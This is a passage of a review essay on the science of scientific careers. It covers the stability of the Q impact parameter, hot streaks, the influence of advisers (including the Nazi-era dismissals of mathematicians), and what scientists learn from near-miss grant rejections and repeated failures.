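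Q was useful for prediction. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers to expect their most-cited one to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 could expect their most-cited one to reach 250. If both doubled their output, the first physicist's most-cited paper would gain about seven citations and the second's more than fifty.

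The researchers also estimated Q from a scientist's first twenty papers and used it to forecast the h-index, the largest number h for which h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. Once the scientists had published forty papers, 71% were within two standard deviations of the forecast. If a constant Q and luck accounted for everything, about 95% should have been. Either Q changes more than the model allows, or the forecasts' uncertainty ranges are too narrow.

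Ranking the physicists by Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index or number of papers. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, considers this much less impressive than it looks. From the published graphs, he estimated that the sample held about 25 laureates and 2,890 other physicists, and that five of the 25 physicists with the highest Q had won the prize. The correlation between being in that top 25 and having a Nobel Prize is only 0.19. But 20% of the top 25 had won, compared with 0.9% of the whole sample. A funder who could back 25 people would welcome that rate, even though 20 of them would never win.

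### What Q might consist of

Simkin's main objection is that popularity isn't the same as quality. He points out that in Janosov and colleagues' data, the number of ratings a book received had almost no correlation with its average rating (0.02), and for films the correlation with critics' scores was 0.15. He concludes that a high Q is more likely to reflect an ability to market work than an ability to do it well.

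A conclusion about novels doesn't easily extend to physics, because scientists often cite a paper when they need its results. Still, citation counts clearly miss some outstanding work. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin notes that a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The list omits Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

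The same paper shows that something like Q can arise without any talent. Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. Later authors copied citations from earlier reference lists and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist was already highly cited, so a lucky start grew into a lasting advantage. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which pure chance would produce 0.2% of the time.

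Real careers fit this explanation only partly. In Simkin's simulation, scientists publish all their papers at the start, so it can't show whether Q would stay the same from early papers to late ones. If a growing reputation attracted citations, later papers should do better than early ones, but Sinatra and colleagues found that they didn't.

An advantage that stays constant is harder to rule out. A physicist who spends a whole career in famous, well-equipped departments may get a boost on every paper, and that boost would be included in Q. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how Q depends on education, institution or gender, and that the mathematics would be the same whatever Q reflects. They did test the influence of teams, and the model still worked when they divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Leaving out any single collaborator also made little difference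 to a scientist's Q.

Another limitation is that the sample of 2,887 physicists is about 1% of the 236,884 authors in the database. Looser criteria gave similar results, but scientists who left early had published too little to study properly. Some of them may have been improving slowly and left before it showed.

Even a perfectly stable Q wouldn't have to be innate. Researchers can calculate it only from published papers, and most scientists write their first ones during a doctorate, under an adviser who may have shaped how they choose problems. The evidence is therefore much stronger that Q is stable by adulthood than that it is innate. Sinatra and colleagues hope that finding out where Q comes from will help people train scientists.

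A more direct test would measure scientists' Q before and after a change in circumstances, such as a move, a large grant or a first laboratory, and compare them with similar scientists who narrowly missed that change. Given the model's variances, about 80 people in each group, with twenty papers each before and after, would be enough to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations. But the citations take ten years to accumulate, and a grant also pays for staff and equipment, which could affect citations on their own. Studying moves between equally wealthy departments would reduce this second problem.

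### Hot streaks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that a scientist's impact can rise for a few years, so the model's assumption that a scientist works at one level for life is too simple. In the records of 20,040 scientists, a person's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, a period when their papers did distinctly better than usual, and most of those had only one. Streaks most commonly lasted a little under four years. The scientists didn't publish more during a streak, and afterwards their impact returned to roughly its earlier level.

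Streaks could begin at any point in a career, which is why the biggest hits had seemed randomly scattered. Lasting differences between people remain, since scientists whose impact was usually higher also had higher impact during their streaks. Q is best understood as an average over ordinary and exceptional years.

For research leadership, the likely cause of a streak matters more than its length. Liu and colleagues mention that a streak might come from one groundbreaking idea that leads to several successful works. A well-chosen research agenda would look much the same from the outside. A group finds a productive problem, publishes four or five influential papers on it and eventually exhausts it.

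If that is what usually happens, a scientist's papers aren't independent of one another, and a record of 50 papers may reflect only five or six choices of problem. The stability of Q would then be much weaker evidence about problem choice than the number of papers suggests. Nanda estimates that researchers get few lessons about choosing problems, and anyone trying to measure that ability from outside has just as few data points.

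The fall in a scientist's impact after a streak is slight evidence against the view that success teaches judgment, because a scientist who had learned to find good problems should keep finding them. But competitors also crowd into a successful area, and the next good problem may be harder to find.

### Predicting who becomes a principal investigator

Early publications also predict who gets to lead. Van Dijk, Manor and Carey (2014), in *Publication metrics and success on the academic job market*, trained a statistical model to predict who would become a principal investigator (PI), using the records of more than 25,000 scientists in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The Scientist's *Can Publication Records Predict Future PIs?* reports that the model's area under the curve was 0.83. Given one future PI and one scientist who never became a PI, the model would rank the future PI higher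 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Hospitalist's *Scientists' success in job market is predictable, study suggests* lists the three main predictors of that success: the number of papers a scientist has published, the impact factor of the journals (roughly, how often other papers cite a typical article there), and the number of papers that drew more citations than expected for their journal.

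The researchers counted anyone with at least three last-author papers as a PI, as Engler and Husemann (2014) explain in *Data constraints, bias and the (mis-)use of scientometrics for predicting academic success*. In biology, the last position usually goes to the head of the laboratory, but as Nature noted in its news coverage, meeting this threshold isn't the same as running a laboratory or having tenure.

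Engler and Husemann also found that PubMed covers medicine well but leaves out many journals in ecology and conservation. It listed only about a fifth of their own papers in ranked journals. The model could therefore count a successful ecologist as someone who never became a PI, and then predict failure for researchers with similar records.

A more basic difficulty is that hiring committees also read publication records. Carey told Nature that, in his experience, they care mainly about how many papers a candidate has and whether they have funding. The model may largely have reproduced the committees' criteria, so its accuracy is not evidence that those criteria pick good research leads. The model also leaves out what the candidates wanted to work on next and whether they could supervise people, both of which are central to the job.

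Future PIs were already publishing more, or in higher-impact journals, in the first year of their careers. A stable trait would explain that, but Engler and Husemann suggest that these researchers may have come from better laboratories. Publication records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the best scientists stood out early

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that the best scientists usually didn't stand out when they were young, which would count against impact being a stable trait. In their review of more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess, they report that in several fields about 90% of early top performers and later top performers are different people. They conclude that early top performance isn't a sensible basis for selection.

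The 90% figure, which is easy to misread, is the share of all international juniors and international adults who weren't in both groups. Of the international juniors, 18% later competed internationally as adults, and 28% of the international adults had been international juniors, which gives an overlap of about 12%. Yet Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that international juniors were 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach that level as adults. Most international adults still came from the other athletes because that group is far larger.

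One comparison covered 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who hadn't won. Early in the 28 years before the award or nomination, the future laureates ranked lower on citations than the other nominees. In another comparison, German Nobel laureates were less likely than winners of Germany's highest national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to get their first professorship. Güllich and colleagues infer that, among the very best, early success goes with a lower eventual peak.

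That inference is doubtful, because nominees aren't a random sample of scientists. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 scientists are early stars, and that 20 of them make a prize-winning discovery, as do 45 of the other 9,000. Early stars are then four times as likely to make one (2% against 0.5%). Suppose also that nominators put forward every early star and every discoverer, and that only the discoverers win. Every losing nominee was an early star, but only 20 of the 65 laureates were. Early success looks like a handicap among the nominees, although it was an advantage in the population. By the review's measure, early stars and laureates in this example are also 98% different people.

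Michel Nivard made this criticism soon after the review appeared. Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes him as calling the negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the point with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. Predictors of success weakened or reversed depending on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

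Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a statistical objection. They replied that range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones) can't produce a negative relationship. That is normally true of range restriction alone, but their reply doesn't address selection on two criteria, which can reverse a correlation, as it did in the simulated medical school.

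Güllich and colleagues' most interesting finding for anyone who trains researchers has a similar problem. Nobel laureates had worked or studied in more fields outside their own than winners of national awards, with an effect size of 0.58. Güllich and colleagues also cite research in which hot streaks followed several years of work in other disciplines or styles. They offer three explanations. Varied experience may help people find the field that suits them, make them better at learning, or protect them from burnout and from getting stuck in work they no longer enjoy. Only the second would clearly be an effect of training on ability. If the first is right, a programme could do as much good by letting people try several research areas and change course early as by teaching them how to choose problems.

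## What future research leaders learn from their advisers

The lasting differences in impact between physicists may come partly from their doctoral advisers. Successful advisers tend to have successful students, but this pattern would appear even if advisers taught their students nothing, because strong students seek out successful advisers, who can choose the best applicants. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case in which students lost or gained good advisers for reasons unrelated to the students.

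### German mathematics after 1933

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines the loss of mathematicians from universities in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians, who accounted for 47% of the field's output when papers are weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while Munich, Hamburg and Tübingen lost none.

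Of the students who took their doctorates in the ten best departments, 25% became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. This difference reveals little about teaching, because outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to write their dissertations. The dismissals, however, changed the teachers for political reasons, regardless of the quality of the students.

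Waldinger therefore compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. Suppose the share of students who publish their dissertation in a top journal falls from 30% to 20% in a department with dismissals, and from 20% to 18% in one without. The first department's stronger students can't explain its larger fall, because it had stronger students before 1933 too. Anything that harmed students everywhere should affect both departments. The estimated damage is the difference between the two falls, 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. This assumes that the departments would have followed the same trend without the dismissals, and Waldinger reports that they had done so beforehand.

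To measure a professor's quality, he added up the citations to their papers in top journals from 1925 to 1932 and divided by eight. A professor with two papers, cited ten and six times, scores 2. A department's quality is the average of its professors' scores, so it rose in Bonn, where the dismissed mathematician scored below his colleagues. Most departments couldn't replace dismissed professors quickly because the states didn't want to pay a successor's salary on top of a pension. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could no longer supervise their students.

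The sample covers 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at one of 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger could follow their whole careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
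| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

If career prospects follow a bell curve, the gains in published dissertations and in professorships each correspond to about 0.35 standard deviations. Times Higher Education reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most, and that Waldinger ruled out a lower ratio of teachers to students as the explanation.

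Waldinger's study is probably the best causal evidence that doctoral teachers affect later careers. It is less clear what exactly the students lost, because Waldinger measured whole departments, so the effect includes seminars and colleagues as well as advisers. Students also changed university about once on average, so some of the best students may have left the damaged departments after 1933, in which case selection could explain part of the effect. Jewish students were leaving Germany too, but excluding them didn't change the results.

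It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from learning judgment. Advisers in mathematics often suggest the dissertation problem, so students who lost a good adviser may have ended up with a worse problem, even if that adviser would not have taught them to find good ones. Lifetime citations include citations to the dissertation, so a student who published nothing else could still count as a success. The effect on professorships is harder to explain this way, but exiled professors were also less able to help former students get chairs in Germany.

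Ordinary staff turnover can also be used to deal with selection, as the dismissals were. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) uses turnover among physics professors this way and estimates the effect of professor quality on doctoral students at 0.54 standard deviations.

### Do star advisers attract the stars?

Research on economists gives more support to the view that successful advisers mostly attract students who would have succeeded anyway. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) linked about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisers. Students of prolific advisers published more, but writing papers with the adviser made no difference.

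Angrist and Diederichs then looked at whole universities, asking, for example, whether Princeton's average graduate did better when Princeton employed more prolific advisers. The average should rise if such advisers improve their students, but stay the same if they only attract the most promising members of each cohort, who would have done well with someone else. The evidence for a causal effect was much weaker at this level. It was strongest for the advisers' own research output.

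Finding only weak evidence for an effect is not a strong reason to doubt it, though. If a star advises two of 25 students and improves each by 0.3 standard deviations, the cohort's average rises by only 0.024 standard deviations, which would be nearly impossible to detect. The staff changes were also much milder than in Germany. A Princeton student who misses out on one excellent economist can usually work with another, while a student in Göttingen in 1934 had lost more than half the department.

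Stricter selection did not visibly help either. These programmes became more selective and spent more on their students, yet the number of papers each graduate published in well-cited journals in the six years after the doctorate changed little after 1989. Competition for space in those journals had increased, so the same number of papers may represent better work. But fewer than 60% of the graduates ever published in any of 137 well-cited journals, even though they had been very strong applicants and had spent years among leading economists.

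### Students of future prizewinners

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to remove the effect of selection by comparing advisers who had looked alike when students chose them. Using data on nearly 40,000 scientists and more than 1.1 million papers, they grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations and whose students had similar prospects. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The students had trained with that mentor before the award, so they couldn't have chosen the mentor because of it.

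Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars". According to Chemistry World, superstars were Academy members who had also won a prize and ranked in the top quarter for citations. Such careers are rare, so most students would not have one even at four times the matched students' rate. For example, if 1% of the matched students won a prize, 2% to 4% of the future prizewinners' students would.

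The result is an association, because matching can only account for what the records contain. Students hear who is doing exciting work long before a prize committee acts, and the best informed may have picked the future winner from a group of mentors who looked identical on paper. The prize could also help former students directly, because existing members of the Academy elect new ones and a prizewinner's nomination carries weight.

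These students were also more likely to pioneer their own topics and to do well in mid-career. Their mid-career success suggests that they learned something from their advisers, since an adviser's name should matter most for a first job. But these advisers became more famous after the students had trained with them, so their names may have helped more later on.

Ma and colleagues found that students had the highest impact when they left their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi explained this to Kellogg Insight by saying that a good mentor's value lies in tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside someone and can't easily get from reading, and that students have to apply it to original work. Someone who stays on the mentor's topic may learn just as much but has to compete with the mentor for credit. Students who leave may also have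 more impact because they were abler and more confident to begin with.

### How far to move from the adviser's topics

Leaving the adviser's topics altogether doesn't seem to be the best choice either. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked two of the mentor's and mentee's combined papers whenever a later paper cited both, and counted clusters of at least ten papers as topics. Topics in which the mentor had published more than in their median topic were primary, and the rest were secondary.

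The network also gave them a measure of how far the student had moved:

distance = average number of links on the shortest path between a student's paper and a mentor's paper

Suppose each person has two papers and the four shortest paths have 1, 2, 2 and 3 links. The distance is then (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2. Xing and colleagues found that, in all three fields, students at a moderate distance had the most citations, and those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer.

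The most successful fifth of students usually mixed their mentor's topics with new ones. Students who overtook their mentors tended to start in the mentor's secondary topics and then move into topics of their own. In chemistry, 37% of all students had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but not in the primary ones, while only 1% did the reverse. Part of this difference arises because mentors have, by definition, published less in their secondary topics and are easier to overtake there.

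The inverted U has a similar weakness. Highly cited papers collect more links, which shortens the paths between them, so students with few citations may look further from their mentors than they are. Xing and colleagues therefore also measured distance using the wording of titles and abstracts, and the inverted U remained.

This is still an association. The study measured distance over whole careers, so success may have given some people the freedom to take up new topics. Its main comparisons also require careers of about thirty years, which leaves out anyone who worked independently early, failed and left science. Going too far could therefore be riskier than it looks.

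A moderate move away from an adviser's work makes sense because the student still knows the methods and which results to trust, but works where the adviser hasn't already taken the best problems. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) found a related pattern among 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields. Those who combined the ideas of their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors tended to do better. Success was more closely related to the postdoctoral mentor than to the doctoral one. That might mean people learn more as postdocs, but postdoctoral mentors can also select better, because their applicants already have a research record.

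### Writing papers with the mentor

In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the conditions associated with success during training are also associated with success afterwards. They studied 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences and counted papers in the 2.6% of journals that scored highest on three citation measures. They treated the three years after graduation as part of training, because doctoral work often takes that long to be published.

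Students who published in these elite journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor, by 0.47 standard deviations, than matched students who did not publish in them.

Afterwards the relationship reversed. Among people who kept publishing in elite journals, each extra ten percentage points of training papers written with the mentor was associated with 4.0% fewer elite papers a year over the next five years and 2.3% fewer over twenty. Someone who had written 80% of their training papers with the mentor would publish about 15% fewer elite papers in those five years than someone who had written 40%. The chance of publishing in an elite journal at all hardly changed.

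Dependence on the mentor could explain this, but so could selection. The statistical model compares students with similar publication records. If two students have equally good records but one wrote nearly everything with the mentor, the other has probably shown more ability to work alone, so we would expect that student to do better later even if collaborating with the mentor did no harm. Zeng and colleagues say they haven't shown causation, and they warn against using their results to recommend less collaboration.

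The best predictor of students' later success was their own early success. Their rate of elite publishing during training correlated 0.82 with their rate over the next five years, while their mentor's h-index at the start of training correlated only 0.17. This seems to suggest that success reflects a stable trait, though the mentor may also have shaped those early papers.

The students' choice of topics is consistent with a gradual departure from their training topics. Those who kept more of them in the first three years after training published more elite papers in years four to ten. But when Zeng and colleagues measured topics and papers over the same ten or twenty years, students who kept more of their training topics published fewer elite papers. Perhaps students do better if they start from familiar problems and move on later, though the researchers couldn't tell from their measures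 whether anyone did so deliberately.

### Group size and the adviser's career stage

An adviser with many students has less time for each. Zeng and colleagues found that larger groups, like close collaboration, were associated with more elite papers during training and slightly fewer afterwards. Having three fellow students instead of one was associated with about 3% fewer elite papers a year over the first five years and 7% fewer over twenty.

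*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* found that students from large groups did better if they stayed in academia but were less likely to stay. Selection could produce both results. Suppose that 20% of students from large groups and 30% from small ones stay, and that staying correlates 0.5 with ability. By the breeders' formula, the average ability of those who stay will be 0.70 standard deviations above that of their starting group for large groups and 0.58 for small ones. Large groups would then appear to train better scientists only because more of their students had left.

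Angrist and Diederichs found no sign that the size of a whole programme does harm. The total research output of a university's economics graduates rose in proportion to their number.

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, August 2026) used 250,838 adviser-student pairs at 312 American universities to compare advisers within ten years of their own doctorate with mid-career advisers (ten to twenty years) and late-career advisers (more than twenty). To make the groups comparable, it matched students on characteristics such as when they had started, what they had already published and their university's rank.

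Students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more. Their productivity exceeded that of late-career advisers' students by 6% of the average output in their field during the doctorate. They were also more likely to get a faculty job in the United States within five years. Their odds differed by 16% from those of mid-career advisers' students and by 28% from those of late-career advisers' students. New professors need publications to get tenure and tend to work more closely with each student, which might explain the pattern.

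Hong and colleagues conclude that senior advisers have other strengths, including an ability to pass on research taste, but the evidence for that ability is thin. Students of late-career advisers scored 0.006 higher on disruption, a measure of how far a paper changes the direction of later work instead of building on earlier work. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the advisers' own disruption scores. Students may have absorbed their adviser's taste, or they may just have worked on the same kind of problem.

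Senior advisers' students also seemed to get jobs at higher-ranked universities, but this result is fragile. Hong and colleagues made thirty comparisons, setting early-career advisers against two other groups of advisers in five fields and three bands of universities. After accounting for students' publications, they found three significant advantages for senior advisers, but chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. None of the three was for the top tenth of universities.

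All of these differences are associations. A new professor and a famous one attract different applicants, and matching on early publications can't capture ambition or originality. A better study would compare students from early and late in the same adviser's career, which Hong and colleagues plan to do with older data.

### How much of this is judgment

An adviser can give a student contacts, a reputation and tacit knowledge, all of which can improve a career. Contacts are the easiest to observe. Xing and colleagues found that students who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact in all three fields they studied. In most of the fields Hong and colleagues studied, students of late-career advisers were more likely to keep working with the adviser's collaborators without the adviser. Such contacts help a research leader recruit people, and their private news of what has failed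 elsewhere can help the leader choose a better problem. But a student could inherit these contacts and still have poor judgment.

An adviser's reputation has even less to do with a student's judgment. A well-known co-author can help a student get into a leading journal, and a strong reference can secure a job, without the student getting any better at choosing problems.

Tacit knowledge can include judgment, but much of it concerns how to make an experiment work or write a paper that reviewers will accept. Setting a research agenda depends on judging which odd result deserves another month of work, or when a project is no longer worth the effort. A student might learn this by watching an adviser abandon a project and hearing the reasons, but none of these studies observed such lessons.

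The clearest evidence that students learn judgment from an adviser would be good choices on problems the adviser had never worked on. Ma and colleagues and Xing and colleagues come closest because they studied students who moved to new topics, but they couldn't rule out that those students were better from the start. Waldinger largely ruled this out, but his outcome measures don't separate choosing a problem from solving it. A stronger study would compare students whose adviser left unexpectedly with similar students whose adviser stayed. Ten years later, experts who didn't know who had trained whom would rate the problems both groups had chosen.

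The timing of an adviser's influence may matter as well. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the Nazi dismissals to examine established professors. The quality of their department colleagues did not affect their productivity, but the quality of their co-authors did. He thinks doctoral students differ because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere and so depend on the people around them. The difference would also fit the idea that researchers learn most from their colleagues early on. Both explanations concern years of daily contact, so they may not apply to mentorships of a few months, such as those in AI alignment, in which a student might see the mentor choose a problem only once.

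## What scientists learn from failed grant applications

Once researchers have left their advisers, they learn largely from what happens to their own work, and a lot of it fails. Grant applications are convenient for studying how they learn from failure, because funders record every attempt and score most of them. But some people give up after a rejection, so any apparent improvement among those who stay could be a selection effect.

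### Just below and just above the funding line

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied scientists who had first applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) within the previous three years. All were applying for an R01, the NIH's most common research grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score each application, and the chance of funding jumps sharply at a cut-off. Applicants can't control their scores precisely, so those just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, except that most of one group gets funded.

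The researchers compared 623 applicants who narrowly missed a grant with 561 who narrowly won one. Before the decision, the groups didn't differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including publications, highly cited papers, years since their first paper and the standing of their institutions.

Over the next ten years, the near-missers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the following five years. Clinical trials made up 4.8% of the near-missers' papers and 3.2% of the winners'. The near-missers had about $290,000 less NIH money per person in the first five years.

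Wang and colleagues also estimate that a near miss added 12.6 percentage points to a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good. Some of these scientists may have stayed in science by finding other funders or moving abroad.

For a whole cohort, the two effects nearly cancel out. Suppose 90 of 100 narrow winners and 78 of 100 near-missers stay, and everyone who stays writes ten papers in five years. At the rates above, the winners would produce 120 hits and the near-missers 126. Wang and colleagues warn against using their results to justify putting obstacles in front of junior scientists.

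### Whether the weaker applicants simply left

Wang and colleagues tested whether departures alone could explain the near-missers' advantage. They removed narrow winners from the comparison until the same share remained in both groups, choosing those with the fewest hits and the most papers, which favoured the remaining winners. The near-missers' odds of a hit were still 17% higher. Without the removal, they were 25% higher in the first five years and 19% higher in the next five.

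This test can fail if near-missers and winners decide differently whether to apply again, as *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) points out. It works if everyone who carried on after a near miss would also have carried on after a win. In the paper's simulation, the 10% of near-missers with the most citations reapply, along with a random 20% of winners. Removing the weaker half of those winners leaves the better half of an ordinary group, which on a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The near-missers who reapply are the top tenth of their group and average 1.75, so they lead by almost a full standard deviation even though nobody has learned anything.

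The NIH departures were far less lopsided than that. If a random 90 of 100 winners and the best 78 of 100 near-missers stayed, the departures alone would make the near-missers look better by only 0.13 standard deviations. But the near-missers' observed advantage, which the departures would have to explain, is also small.

Traag and colleagues repeated the comparison using 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Among applicants near the funding line who applied again five years later, those who had been rejected published papers in between with 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the earlier winners. When the researchers counted everyone near the line, including those who never reapplied, they found no significant difference. This suggests that rejection mainly affected who reapplied.

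A referee who reviewed *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* for the journal eLife noted that the advantage seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. When Traag and colleagues looked at ten years instead of five, they found the advantage at none of the six funders.

The replication doesn't fully refute the NIH result. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted scientists as active if they were still publishing, which should reduce the bias from reapplication. Most programmes in the replication also had no exact cut-off, so their near-missers and narrow winners may have been less alike than those at the NIH. Still, it now seems doubtful that rejection generally makes scientists better, even if it did at the NIH.

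It is also unclear what the NIH near-missers would have learned. If they had become better at choosing problems, one might expect a visible change in what they worked on. Wang and colleagues checked whether they had turned to more novel research, changed direction, moved to another institution or found more eminent co-authors. None of these explained the advantage, separately or together. The near-missers tended slightly to move into popular topics, but accounting for this didn't shrink the gap. The researchers suspect that effort or determination, which their data couldn't capture, played a part.

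Another possibility is that the winners were tied to the projects they had proposed, while the near-missers were free to drop theirs. But the winners' papers did not do significantly better in years six to ten, after a typical five-year grant would have ended.

### What an early win brings

A narrow rejection can affect a career for years even if it doesn't affect the research. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. Of the applicants just above the funding line, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. After eight years, the narrow winners had won about €180,000 more in later grants than the near-missers. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near-missers. Sociologists call this tendency of success to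 bring more success the Matthew effect.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the near-missers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. This difference in application rates wasn't due to people leaving academia or the country. If the near-missers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of one in four, about 15% of them would have won. Their lower application rate therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest came from the winners' higher success rate of 44%.

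However, Bol and colleagues found that applicants just above the funding line did no better than those just below it in publications, citations or h-index, either before or after the competition. They suggest that later panels may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or that the grant gave winners the time and resources to write better proposals. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern among applicants in the United Kingdom. Winners brought in more research income afterwards but showed no other overall difference in output, although women who won gained citations compared with women who didn't.

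Traag and colleagues found a smaller advantage near the funding cutoff, where 20% of early winners and 18% of rejected applicants later won a grant. Using a statistical model of all applicants, they attribute the advantage mainly to winners applying more often. They found no consistent sign that reviewers scored previous winners more highly.

Grant income and job titles are therefore weak evidence of research-leadership judgment. In the Netherlands, two groups whose research had about the same measured impact ended up with quite different amounts of money and different chances of a professorship. Using past grants to identify people with good research agendas partly rewards those who were lucky with an earlier panel.

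The same results bear on whether leading a project is good practice for choosing the next one. A grant gives a young scientist the means to pursue their own idea. If pursuing it taught them much about choosing problems, winners' later papers should have had more impact than those of rejected applicants. In the Dutch and British studies, they generally didn't. This is only modest evidence against learning by doing, because better judgment doesn't always lead to more citations and many rejected applicants probably led projects with money from elsewhere.

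### Why some people keep failing without improving

A single rejection may be too little experience to learn from. In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed people and organisations through repeated failures, using 776,721 R01 applications by 139,091 scientists, records of 58,111 start-ups, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. Success meant winning the grant, taking the company public or selling it at a high price, or killing at least one person.

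The last failure before a success was typically better than the first, which would not happen if success were only a matter of luck. But runs of failures were longer than chance would produce, so not everyone was learning steadily, since that would have kept the runs short.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt consists of separate parts. For a grant application, these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the plan for managing data. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. Before a new attempt, the applicant looks back over the last k attempts, finds the best version of each part, and either reuses it or writes a new one with a random score. The better the old version is, the less likely the applicant is to replace it:

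chance of rewriting = (1 − best score)^α

A higher α means that a person is more willing to leave good work alone.

If α = 0.6, an applicant has a 0.01^0.6, or about 6%, chance of rewriting a part that scores 0.99 on each attempt, and the new version will almost certainly be worse. An applicant who looks back only one attempt then loses the good version, on average after about 16 attempts. Only one new version in 100 is this good, so the applicant loses good versions faster than they find them.

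An applicant who looks back two attempts can return to a good version after writing a worse one, and loses it only after writing two worse ones in a row, which takes about 270 attempts on average. Good versions then last longer than it takes to find them, so they accumulate and the application keeps improving.

The threshold is k = 1/α, or 1.67 in this example. People above it keep improving, while those below it may improve slightly at first but then stagnate, even though they do more rewriting than those who succeed. Drawing on the last three attempts is enough to improve as fast in the long run as drawing on every past failure. A small difference in how much two people reuse from past attempts can therefore lead to very different outcomes, even if they start out alike.

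Reuse also saves time, so the model predicts that people who are improving will try again sooner and sooner. Among scientists who eventually won a grant, the gaps between failures shrank roughly in proportion to n^−0.35, where n is the number of failures so far. If the first gap was twelve months, the second would be about nine and the fourth about seven. The gaps didn't shrink systematically among scientists who never succeeded and had not applied for at least five years.

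Applicants who eventually won a grant and those who did not had failed about equally often before their last attempt. Among those with at least five failures, the two groups also scored about the same on their first applications, but the eventual winners scored higher on their second. The timing of the first three failures was enough to rank a future winner above a future non-winner about 70% of the time.

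The difference in timing is well supported by data from tens of thousands of scientists, but the difference in scores is much less certain because it comes from several hundred and is barely statistically significant. Yin and colleagues also couldn't check whether the unsuccessful scientists had reused too little, because they measured reuse by tracking subject terms in application abstracts and had enough abstracts only for the successful group.

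A simpler explanation for the timing is that some people lose interest or turn to other funders, so they don't speed up and eventually stop applying. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that the unsuccessful group was putting its effort elsewhere, given the commitment these activities require. But they acknowledge in their preprint, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, that their data don't include attempts made elsewhere, such as applications to other funders.

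If the model is broadly right, people learn little from repetition alone, and they can gain very different amounts from the same number of failures. The difference isn't necessarily innate, because in the model k reflects a person's organisation and field as well as their own habits. A mentor could easily teach someone to keep old reviews and reuse whatever scored well. Yin and colleagues only observed applicants, so it remains unknown whether teaching this habit would help.

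Even if it did, it would help most with the parts of an application that reviewers can judge straight away. The model assumes that people learn how good each part was before they try again, but applicants rarely learn this about their choice of problem. An applicant could keep every section the reviewers liked and become very good at winning grants without getting any better at deciding what to study.

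## Leadership training and manager selection in companies

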